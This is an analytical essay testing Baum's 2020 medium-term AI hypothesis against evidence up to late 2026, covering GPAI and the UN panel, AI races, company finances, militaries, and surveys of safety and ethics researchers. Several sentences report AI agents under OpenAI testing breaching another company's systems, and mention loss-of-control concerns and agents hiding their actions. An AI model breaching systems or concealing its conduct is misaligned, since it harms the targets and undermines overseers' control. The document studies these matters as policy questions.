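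METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Shah and colleagues hope that safety research can keep up with an acceleration in AI R&D because AI will do more of the safety work. This depends on how much of their AI labour companies assign to safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

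## Checking whether institutions, companies and social issues carry over

Either AI technology or the society around it can change while the other stays much the same, so *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* looks at four areas of society separately. Baum called this a partial picture, shaped by the author's own expertise.

| Area | What Baum expected in 2020 | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
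|---|---|---|---|
| Governance institutions | New bodies could last through the medium term | They still exist and still do their original job | They close, or keep only their names |
| Collective action | Global regulation stays modest, chip makers have little reason to help, and voluntary cooperation might work | Voluntary agreements but no strong treaty | A binding global regime |
| Companies | Research towards AGI might pay in the short term | Profits from products built on the way to AGI | AGI research that depends on donors or grants |
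| Militaries | They stay involved throughout | Continued funding, use and planning | Withdrawal from AI |

Baum thought the evidence on governance institutions strongly supported the medium-term AI hypothesis and the evidence on militaries gave it some support. The evidence on collective action was ambiguous, and the answer for companies depended on a question that Baum left to future research.

### Governance institutions

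Institutions can outlast the circumstances that produced them. Baum's example is the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members are a legacy of the Second World War. Brazil and India have a case for joining them, but Argentina and Pakistan might object, so the permanent membership stays the same. If AI institutions are as durable, choices that governments made around 2020 could still matter when somebody builds AGI.

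Baum's main example was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Canada and France first proposed it as the International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), the United States at first stayed out, then joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and isolate China. The name changed because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC. Fifteen founding members launched GPAI that year.

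GPAI soon had problems with its structure, budget and mission. Centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw nearly all the substantive work, so other members felt the two founders were in control. Contributions were small or voluntary, and staff kept leaving. The experts thought their job was to recommend policy, but several governments insisted that they should only produce practical tools. Brookings blames this confusion for a shortage of useful results. Meanwhile, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that hosted GPAI's secretariat, was producing its own definition of AI and tracking AI incidents.

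According to a concept note from GPAI (2024), the hosting agreement was due to end in December 2023, and the members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended the old agreement by six months and considered either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging with the OECD's work on AI under the GPAI name. They chose to merge, and in July the OECD (2024) announced the new partnership with 44 countries.

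GPAI has survived as a body. According to *About our work, partnerships and governance*, it has 46 member countries, plus the European Union, and more than 500 experts. At a February meeting, ministers welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members and discussed tracking AI policies, improving a voluntary reporting scheme and analysing AI agents (GPAI, 2026). But control has moved from the two centres to the member governments, which must now approve anything that carries the GPAI name.

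GPAI never became the IPCC for AI that it was originally meant to be. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, written after the merger, describes only a "patchwork" of institutions, reports and declarations. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established a body much closer to the original idea, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and it appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026.

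The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the UN panel with the IPCC. The IPCC takes six to seven years to produce each assessment, and governments approve its summaries. The UN panel must report every year and is meant to be independent of governments, so it can keep up with AI better, but its reports get less review. Four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies, so its independence from industry is less certain.

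| Function | Who was to do it in 2020 | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science for governments | GPAI, in the founders' original plan | The UN panel |
| Turn principles into practical tools | GPAI | GPAI, now merged with the OECD's AI work |
| Bring governments together to discuss AI | GPAI, with 15 founding members | GPAI and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

Baum was right that GPAI might last, but the role that made it comparable to the IPCC has moved to the UN panel. Although the panel is new, that role dates from before 2020. Someone who checked only whether each institution existed would miss the move and might miss the role's earlier origin.

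Some of the opposition has carried over too. The United States, which had disliked the IPCC model, asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The United Nations reports that 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The experts' terms end in February 2029, so it is too early to say whether the panel will last as long as the IPCC.

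Baum also noticed that the early GPAI documents covered privacy, trust, the future of work and human rights, but gave no sign of interest in AGI. Baum thought this could change if people who cared about the long term took part. Something similar happened at the UN. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the panel's first thematic brief was about losing human control of AI. The panel announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had breached another company's systems.

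### Collective action

A collective action problem arises when each developer does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves them all worse off. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both develop AI carefully. If only one hurries, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. If both hurry, each gains 1. Each company gains more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and each gains 1 instead of 3.

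*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* studies a more detailed version, in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more companies, a larger proportion goes to speed, which raises the risk of disaster if AGI arrives. Beyond a critical market size, companies keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. The paper's mathematical model shows that such a race is possible, but it does not measure how close real companies are to one.

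Baum considered three kinds of solution, which come from research on shared resources such as fisheries and forests: government regulation, private ownership and self-organisation.

#### Regulation

Baum thought a powerful world regulator was very unlikely, because countries do not want to give up sovereignty over something so important to their economies and armed forces. Even a modest treaty would be hard to agree on, since AI can be developed anywhere and some countries have much better access to it than others.

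So far, that forecast has held up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that governments would build in five phases, from joint tests of new models to trial inspections of data centres. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews ideas for a treaty and recommends a conditional one. Governments have agreed on something much weaker than either proposal. In February 2026, 88 countries, including the United States and China, adopted a declaration on AI in New Delhi (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). It has seven broad pillars, such as economic growth and "secure and trusted systems".

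The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Its co-chairs found that governments still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The next Dialogue, in May 2027, is supposed to help them agree on which areas to prioritise. Such an agreement would fall far short of a treaty, but it could be a step towards one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the view that climate and biodiversity agreements first needed a shared understanding of the science, and the UN's scientific panel might supply this for AI.

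Baum's forecast was about global rules, but regional rules can be stronger. The European Union, for example, adopted a binding AI law in 2024.

#### Private ownership and chip makers

The owner of a forest has a reason to preserve it and can charge people to use it. Private ownership doesn't work as well for AI software, which is easy to copy. Baum thought hardware was more promising, because chip factories are large, visible and hard to move. In principle, the few companies that make the most advanced chips could refuse to supply developers who would not cooperate on safety. Baum thought Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, all founded between 1968 and 1987, were likely to remain important.

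The weakness, as Baum pointed out, is that a chip maker would pay for such a policy while everyone else got most of the benefit. That cost is now much clearer. By late 2026 Anthropic alone had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A supplier that insisted on slower development would turn away some of the largest orders in the industry's history.

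Hardware may still help, but through regulation. In its last phase, the proposed international agency would inspect data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the chips' monitoring features. Governments would then provide the incentive that the manufacturers lack. The approach would work less well if dangerous models came to need only modest hardware, as Kembery expects them to.

#### Self-organisation

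Communities sometimes manage a shared resource without a government or a single owner. Baum's main example of this in AI was the Partnership on AI, which brings developers together with groups such as Amnesty International to promote ethical principles. The Chinese company Baidu had joined in 2018, and Baum took this as a sign that the Partnership's emphasis on human rights would not limit it to the West.

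Baidu left the organisation in June 2020, within weeks of Baum's paper. Its departure removed Baum's evidence that the organisation could bridge the divide between China and the West, where cooperation is hardest, though one departure does not show that self-organisation fails.

Baum's other evidence was that many AGI projects shared staff or worked together. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found the same pattern a few months later among 72 active projects in 37 countries. They saw much potential for cooperation on safety, partly because most projects were in the United States or countries allied with it. Shared staff make cooperation easier, but they don't give companies a reason to cooperate. Most of the projects surveyed were not working on safety at all, and some openly dismissed it.

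Voluntary arrangements continue in other forms, such as METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. Such outside scrutiny is useful, but it depends on each company's consent, so it does little to stop a competitor from hurrying.

### Companies

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) introduced the term "AGI profit–R&D synergy" for any situation in which long-term research and development (R&D) towards AGI produces short-term profits. In this situation, every step towards AGI also makes a better product, so anyone who wants a company to slow the research is asking it to give up income. Otherwise, the company has to fund AGI research from other sources and can stop without losing customers.

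In 2020 it was hard to say whether the synergy would appear. About half of the 72 projects were in private companies, and many hoped to sell AGI as a product, but few gave profit as a goal. The four largest projects were Google's DeepMind, OpenAI (which Fitzgerald and colleagues classed as a nonprofit), and two academic projects trying to simulate the brain.

Anthropic's accounts are a good test for 2026 because the company sells access to the same series of models that it is trying to make more capable. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) gives its revenue for July to September as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. The growth rate in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) implies revenue of about $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025. These sales show that customers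 are willing to pay for models developed on the way to AGI.

The evidence on profit is less clear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue. On a strict reading of Baum's definition, Anthropic did not have the synergy in the third quarter.

This reading is probably too strict, because a growing company pays for its next model while it is still selling the last one. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $15 billion the following year, when the company also spends $20 billion on its successor. The company reports a loss of $5 billion that year, although the first model made a profit of $5 billion. The company's overall profit depends on whether the successor also earns back its cost. If each model costs more than it ever earns, there is no synergy,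 and the company is relying on investors who expect one.

For governance, that expectation may matter as much as the profit. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year on average. At the end of October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year. The company therefore needs to keep growing to meet these costs, and a long pause for safety would be very expensive. Baum worried about financial incentives that conflict with the public interest, and commitments on this scale create such an incentive even before there is a steady profit.

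AI programming help also connects the near term to the long term. It is an ordinary commercial product that raises familiar questions about jobs and reliability, and the same ability helps Anthropic's researchers build the next model. A presentist and a futurist would therefore have different reasons to study it.

Baum also predicted that AI companies might copy the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which funded apparently independent research groups to cast doubt on the risks of their products. The 2020 paper's example is a think tank's warning about "techno-panic", though Baum could not establish who funded the think tank and made no accusation. It would be odd for the industry to question whether AGI is possible now that the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia have suggested it is already here, but companies could still play down the dangers while advertising the capabilities. Checking this would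 require records of who pays for research and lobbying.

### Militaries

Armed forces have funded AI research for decades and plan far ahead, so Baum considered it highly likely that they would stay involved throughout the medium term. The US Department of Defense had already shown some interest in AGI by asking a group of scientific advisers about it, who published a report in 2017. But Baum saw no sign of a major military programme to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues agreed, finding military connections in only nine of the 72 projects, mostly involving basic research.

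The military is still involved, but it now also buys from the companies closest to AGI. Most of the earlier military connections that Baum knew of were research grants to American academic groups. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to adapt leading commercial models for national security.

Interest in AGI itself has spread further into politics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a forum held at the US Capitol in September 2025 about what AGI and other advanced AI could mean for national security. Two nonprofits arranged the forum, so it is better evidence of what policymakers were hearing than of what the armed forces were planning. A secret military AGI project would leave few public traces, so finding no sign of one in public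 sources is only weak evidence that none exists.

Baum expected militaries to be a constructive influence in some ways, because they care about reliability and want to avoid unintended consequences. Their caution may depend on whether their countries are at peace. Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research compared autonomous weapons with submarines. The United States opposed unrestricted submarine warfare until the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, then immediately changed its position. Asked whether his country would keep opposing autonomous weapons, Schuette replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" If he is right, military involvement will probably carry over to the long term, but militaries could suddenly abandon their restraint if war broke out.

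### Privacy, bias and job loss

Parson and colleagues (2019) listed transparency, bias, privacy and liability among the near-term social issues. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, gave a similar list and added surveillance, deepfakes and unemployment. They expected many effects seen as near-term to grow and become more disruptive as AI became more capable.

An issue persists if it has much the same cause and affects people in much the same way. It has changed in scale if the same kind of harm can now reach many more people or areas of life. It has been displaced if another problem has taken its place.

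| Issue | Typical concern around 2020 | Typical concern in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Programs that treat groups unfairly | The same, in more general systems | Persists |
| Privacy | Companies combine large amounts of personal data | People also give AI assistants access to messages and files | Changed in scale |
| Job loss | AI replaces people in particular jobs | One system can do parts of many jobs | Changed in scale |
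| Liability | Who pays when someone follows bad advice from AI | Who pays when an AI agent acts wrongly | Persists |
| Transparency | Explaining how a program reached a decision | Detecting an agent that hides what it is doing | Partly displaced |

The results are judgements, some better supported than others. *The Gender Code* (2025) describes continuing efforts by international organisations, including GPAI, to set standards against gender bias in AI. It also warns that anti-feminist movements and pressure for deregulation threaten recent gains. This shows that bias is still a policy issue, but not whether AI systems have become more or less biased.

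The range of jobs linked to AI has widened. Parson and colleagues mentioned drivers, pharmacists, stockbrokers and lawyers, among others whose decisions AI might support or replace. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) describes AI as already reshaping accounting, law, education, translation, advertising and software engineering. Makrehchi thinks that AI mostly automates tasks within jobs rather than eliminating whole jobs, so a longer list of affected occupations does not measure job losses.

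An issue can also lose attention while the harm continues. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* covers human rights, the economy and child safety as well as security, but its first thematic brief was about loss of control. If governments have time for only one AI problem, an alarming new one may push bias off the agenda without reducing it. A survey of what policymakers discuss would then suggest that bias had been displaced, even though a survey of job applicants might show no change.

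### When the label stays but the problem changes

A word such as "bias" can make an issue look more continuous than it is. Suppose ten employers each use a different program to screen applicants, and each program has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular qualified person. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers instead use the same model, and it makes the same decision every time, the chance is 20%.

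The error rate at each employer is the same in both cases, so an inspector who checked the employers one at a time would notice no difference. But in the first case a rejected applicant can try elsewhere, and in the second she may be shut out of an entire profession. The problem has changed from unfair decisions by individual employers to dependence on a single supplier. Checking each employer is no longer enough, and a regulator might also have to require some variety in the models employers use.

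Privacy problems have changed in a similar way. A law against collecting data without permission helps when a company gathers records secretly. It helps less when someone connects an AI agent to her email and the agent then includes a private detail in a message to a stranger, because she agreed to the access, though not to the disclosure.

Retraining, the old remedy for job loss, may now steer workers toward the wrong jobs. Retraining drivers as bookkeepers made sense when AI seemed likely to take over driving first, but less so if general-purpose models can do much of the bookkeeping.

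In each case, it helps to ask whether the remedy people proposed around 2020 would still work. If so, the issue has probably carried over in substance as well as name. If not, presentists may still care about it, since the people and values they want to protect are the same, but they will need new research and policies.

### Whether society can absorb the changes

Makrehchi proposes five tests for whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies or breaking with it. Under the fifth, the "Socioeconomic Absorption Test", AI is continuing the pattern if labour markets, education systems and law adapt within years, while a discontinuity is more likely if AI overwhelms them within months.

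The test is useful because, unlike a benchmark, it compares the pace of change with how fast institutions can adapt. Makrehchi expects society to pass it in most respects, but sees a risk of extreme exceptions. Printing, industrialisation and the internet were all disruptive, and societies eventually developed rules and institutions for each, though this took decades for the printing press.

There is some evidence that institutions are struggling to keep up. Bengio said in July 2026 that AI capabilities were outpacing "governments' ability to adapt", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Even the UN panel, which was quick by the standards of international institutions, published its preliminary report just over ten months after the General Assembly established it. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four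 months, as METR's measurements suggest, that length grew almost sixfold in that time.

This doesn't mean that society has failed the test, since a government can be slow to respond without being overwhelmed. The panel's warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities is also more relevant to another of Makrehchi's tests, whether harm is growing faster than oversight.

The test doesn't cover an institution that neither adapts within years nor collapses within months. It also doesn't define what counts as adapting. Passing a law is easy to observe, but the law may not work. Comparing how long an institution takes to respond with how long the problem stays the same would make the test more precise. A law that takes two years to write has about three useful years if the problem changes every five years, but if the problem changes every six months, it will have changed four times before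 the law takes effect.

The test may also give different results for its three institutions. Employers can change their hiring within weeks, while a school system may need years to train teachers and replace its exams, so an average would hide the slowest institution. Even if a society adapts in time overall, some people may be harmed in the process. Makrehchi notes that in the Industrial Revolution, displacement often came before the benefits spread.

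## Judging the medium-term AI hypothesis

Even if techniques and social issues carried over perfectly from one period to the next, that might not make anyone care about the years in between. Judging the medium-term AI hypothesis therefore requires comparing what carries over with what presentists and futurists value.

### Whether people should care and whether they do

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum separates a normative form of the hypothesis from an empirical one. The normative form is that presentists and futurists should consider the medium term important, given what they already value. The empirical form is that they do consider it important, or would if they had a chance to think about it.

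Suppose a presentist campaigns against programs that unfairly refuse people loans, and that AI agents will decide most loan applications in the 2030s. Her values give her a reason to care about those agents, so the normative form holds for her. But if she thinks about them and still decides that today's cases deserve all her attention, the empirical form fails for her.

Baum considered the empirical form ultimately more important, because the purpose was to bring real people together. But asking them for their views was beyond the scope of the paper, so Baum mostly argued for the normative form. Baum also thought the two groups were unlikely to have found common ground in the medium term by 2020, since hardly anyone was paying attention to it.

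The hypothesis requires only one intermediate period that matters to both groups. A dead zone in one part of the medium term therefore doesn't refute it if the groups' interests overlap in another part.

The reference date matters here too. Presentists in December 2026 obviously have reason to care about AI agents, which already exist. A harder and more useful test is whether presentists in May 2020 had reason to care about agents that nobody yet knew how to build.

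Baum also argued that the medium term matters for its own sake, because AI will affect the people who live then and people today may be able to influence how. This argument holds even if presentists and futurists never agree.

### Shared technology and shared social issues

Baum describes two routes by which the hypothesis could be true. One is through technology, if medium-term AI resembles today's systems and also influences AGI. Safety research can follow this route. For example, Dario Amodei and colleagues framed a 2016 research agenda in terms of near-term AI, and Amodei described the same work as relevant to long-term AI.

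The other route is through society. Medium-term AI might raise issues like today's, and the society of the time might influence how people build AGI. In Baum's example of autonomous weapons, a presentist may worry about whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians, and a futurist may worry that competition over such weapons will feed a race to build AGI.

The routes may appeal to different futurists. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, some futurists want to build advanced AI as an intellectual achievement, while others are ethically concerned about AI's long-term effects. The first group has a reason to follow the technology but less reason to care about weapons policy. A survey that grouped the two together could therefore underestimate how much the ethically motivated futurists care about social issues.

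### Whether continuity is necessary or enough

Baum expected the hypothesis to hold if there was enough continuity between the periods. But continuity is not strictly necessary, because a completely new problem can matter to both presentists and futurists. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached another company's systems, a problem with little precedent in the AI of May 2020. A presentist could care because a real company had suffered a break-in, and a futurist could care because a more capable AI might escape its developers' control in a similar way. Continuity does make it easier to recognise a problem's importance in advance, and few presentists in 2020 could have foreseen this one.

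Continuity is not enough either, because something has to affect the long term as well as last until then. The targeting program that Baum imagined in a B-52H would stay the same for decades, but futurists could reasonably ignore it because it would have little influence on AGI. Stix and Maas note that futurists may discount near-term issues if they expect much larger trends to outweigh the effects. Their reply is that these issues can leave society more vulnerable to advanced AI later, though they do not estimate by how much.

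Presentists may also have no interest in the future at all. Baum accepts that the hypothesis fails for strict presentists like these, but thinks many presentists care about more lasting issues, such as social justice or armed conflict.

Too much continuity could make the medium term redundant. If biased hiring software will work the same way in 20 years, a presentist can work only on today's software. The medium term deserves separate attention when a familiar problem changes enough that today's solutions stop working.

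Better evidence about continuity may not settle the matter. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes history rather than about the technology itself. They focus on whether AGI would transform society. If they are right, a presentist and a futurist could agree about every benchmark and still disagree about whether the medium term leads to anything extraordinary.

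### A simple model of the two groups' interest

Baum's two sketches show presentists' interest falling and futurists' interest rising. The curves overlap in one sketch and leave a dead zone between them in the other. They are roughly exponential, but Baum says there is "no particular basis" for this shape and that they could just as easily have had another.

Writing the sketches as equations makes it easier to see what the result depends on. Let t be the number of years since the reference date, and let T be the number of years from the reference date until someone builds long-term AI. Then:

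presentist interest = exp(−t/p)

futurist interest = exp(−(T − t)/f)

Presentist interest starts at 1 and falls to about 0.37 after p years. Futurist interest is about 0.37 at f years before long-term AI arrives and reaches 1 when it arrives. A period counts as important to a group if the group's interest is at least h.

Presentists are then interested until year p·ln(1/h), and futurists are interested from year T − f·ln(1/h). The two overlap only if futurists' interest begins before presentists' interest ends, which requires:

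T ≤ (p + f)·ln(1/h)

The table gives some results with invented numbers.

| p and f | h | T | Presentists interested until | Futurists interested from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years each | 0.25 | 15 | Year 11.1 | Year 3.9 | Overlap of about 7 years |
| 8 years each | 0.25 | 40 | Year 11.1 | Year 28.9 | Dead zone of about 18 years |
| 3 years each | 0.25 | 15 | Year 4.2 | Year 10.8 | Dead zone of about 7 years |
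| 8 years each | 0.5 | 15 | Year 5.5 | Year 9.5 | Dead zone of about 4 years |

With the values in the first row, the interests overlap as long as AGI arrives within about 22 years of May 2020, or by mid-2042. Khoja's estimate of the end of 2028 is well within this limit. The expert panel's date of 2050 is outside it and would leave a dead zone from about 2031 to 2039.

The overlap also has to come after developers build a new form of AI, since otherwise it belongs to the near term. In the first row, the overlap runs from about year 4 to year 11. If agents were the first new form, they appeared around year 3, so the whole overlap is in the medium term. Someone with a stricter standard might say that no new form appeared until year 12. The groups would then share an interest only in near-term AI, and the hypothesis would be false.

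Continuity lengthens p and f. If presentists' interest is proportional to how much of what they care about today remains, a loss of about 12% a year gives a p of 8 years, and a loss of about 28% a year gives a p of 3 years. The same applies to futurists, because an early law or technique can influence AGI only if it or its effects last until AGI arrives. Halving a 12% annual loss would roughly double both p and f, and the two groups' interests could then overlap even if AGI took about 45 years to arrive.

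Attitudes matter as well as continuity. Continuity cannot lengthen p for someone who cares only about the present. People also act on when they expect AGI to arrive, and they may be wrong. If futurists expect it in 15 years but it takes 40, they will become interested in year 4 instead of year 29, and the two groups may cooperate during what would otherwise have been a dead zone.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives reason to think such expectations have changed. He reports that estimates of the time until a critical breakthrough were typically in decades as late as 2021 but often under ten years by 2024. He therefore suggests no longer calling these concerns "long-term". In the model, a smaller expected T brings futurists' interest closer to the present.

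The shape of the curves can reverse the result. Suppose presentist interest falls linearly from 1 at the reference date to 0 when AGI arrives, while futurist interest rises linearly from 0 to 1. With h at 0.25 and T at 40, both groups are interested from year 10 to year 30, almost exactly the dead zone in the exponential version. But with linear curves, the two periods of interest overlap however long AGI takes. If it took 500 years, presentists would stay interested for 375 of them, which is hard to believe. The model is therefore useful for deciding what to measure, but it is not evidence that the hypothesis is true.

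### Evidence from research papers

Much of the available evidence is about the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" communities, which only roughly match presentists and futurists. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analyses co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It reports that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same community. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the community labels at random.

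The separation is real, but weaker than some of the paper's other figures make it look. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities, which the paper treats as a sign of fragility. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration seems to come from how scientists collaborate in general. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields, so many don't belong clearly to either community.

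Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say about the other field. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Only 163 papers scored at least 3 on either scale:

- 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion of their differences.
- 59 engaged with the other field and tried to connect the two.
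- 32 engaged with the other field mainly to reject its approach.

The researchers call the remaining papers disengaged and describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute. The scores cannot show that anyone refused, because someone writing about a technical fault in image recognition may have had no reason to mention ethics. The exact counts are also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers by hand, they agreed only modestly with the model until they read its explanations and reconsidered some of their own scores.

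The few papers that do engage are more encouraging, as they contested only about 1% of the risks and remedies that the researchers recorded. Those that discuss races between AI developers largely agree that competition undermines safety, and differ mainly over whether anyone can enforce cooperation. This supports the route through society, because a race can harm people now and affect how companies build AGI.

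Risks from multiple AI agents are another shared concern that can go unnoticed. Safety researchers worry that many agents could be dangerous together even if each is safe alone, and ethics researchers worry that agents built from the same components could all fail in the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that addressed these risks across the two fields.

Co-authorship doesn't measure whether people consider the medium term important, because two researchers can both care about AI agents without writing a paper together, and can disagree about the future even if they do.

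### Evidence from surveys and experiments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts more directly about their beliefs. They answered on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
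| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Overall, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both, because the two figures add up to 119%. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes from AI that falls short of AGI, as we would expect if the hypothesis were true. Others may have answered inconsistently. Field also defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, so an AI could reach Baum's long-term boundary without counting as AGI.

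Safety researchers were also the most likely to think that existing methods can lead to AGI, so they had more reason than the academics to see today's techniques as part of the long-term problem. However, only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from a single fellowship programme. The survey had no separate category for AI ethics researchers, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

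Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about existential threats, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

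Headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. In one experiment, these headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the next experiment. People also still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

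This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which the public can only worry about one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about researchers and funders, who have to divide limited money and working hours. Häggström cites an early study suggesting that attention and resources for AI ethics grew during 2023, after two open letters about extreme risks. He cautions that many other things happened that year, including the release of GPT-4.

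People who agree on the conclusion can also still quarrel. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the result of Hoes and Gilardi but objects angrily to Hoes's description of existential concerns as "sci-fi doom". Häggström, who works mainly on AI safety, thinks that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's paper counts partly support him. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach, but only about 1.5% of the ethics papers did so.

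Nearer problems may attract public interest more easily. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, while campaigns centred on extinction have not led to lasting public action. A futurist who wants public support might therefore choose to talk about medium-term problems, even if they don't think those problems are especially important.

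AlgorithmWatch is a presentist organisation that concentrates on AI's current effects. Writing for it in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explicitly take "mid-term" risks seriously, along with current and long-term ones. But they consider near-term and long-term perspectives "structurally at odds" as long as futurists multiply small chances of extinction by enormous numbers of future people. They argue that present harms can never outweigh the result of that calculation.

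Their objection exposes a weakness in the hypothesis, because people can agree that something is important without agreeing to work on it. Suppose a futurist rates medium-term agents at 7 out of 10 and extinction at 10, and always funds the top priority first. The agents may get no funding, even though both groups call them important.

### Asking both groups directly

Stix and Maas suggest interviews or comprehensive opinion surveys to find out why the communities differ. A study designed to test the empirical form of the hypothesis could work like this:

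1. Recruit people from AI ethics conferences, safety laboratories and other places where presentists and futurists work.
2. Ask how much attention existing AI and human-level AI deserve, and use the answers to classify people. Job titles are a poor substitute, and some people will belong to both groups or neither.
3. Describe several systems that have no clear path in December 2026 and fall short of human-level general intelligence, such as a weapon that can reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Avoid the phrase "medium-term", which may put people off.
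4. Randomly change the descriptions, so that some people read about a familiar technique or social issue and others about a new one. Also vary whether the system is likely to influence AGI.
5. Ask people to rate each system's importance and to divide a fixed budget between near-term, medium-term and long-term AI.
6. Let them read and discuss arguments for and against, then ask again.

The random changes would test Baum's inference from continuity to importance. The inference would look sound if presentists rated the familiar versions much higher and futurists rated a system higher when it could influence AGI. The second round of questions is needed because the hypothesis's empirical form includes what people would think after reflection.

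Researchers should decide in advance what counts as agreement, for example a majority of each group rating the same system at least 7 out of 10. Averages over all the systems could mislead, because presentists might care only about a weapon and futurists only about an AI that helps with research. The medium term would then be important to both groups, as the hypothesis requires, but they would have nothing to work on together.

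The sample must be fairly large. With ten people in a group, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points requires about 385 people in each group. That many futurists may not be willing to take part, but 100 per group would reduce the margin to about 10 points.

Such a survey could test the hypothesis only for the December 2026 reference date. People now know what happened after May 2020, and they can't reliably ignore it when asked what they would have thought at the time. For the earlier date, researchers would have to use documents from that period, such as research agendas and grant applications.

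### Cooperating without agreeing

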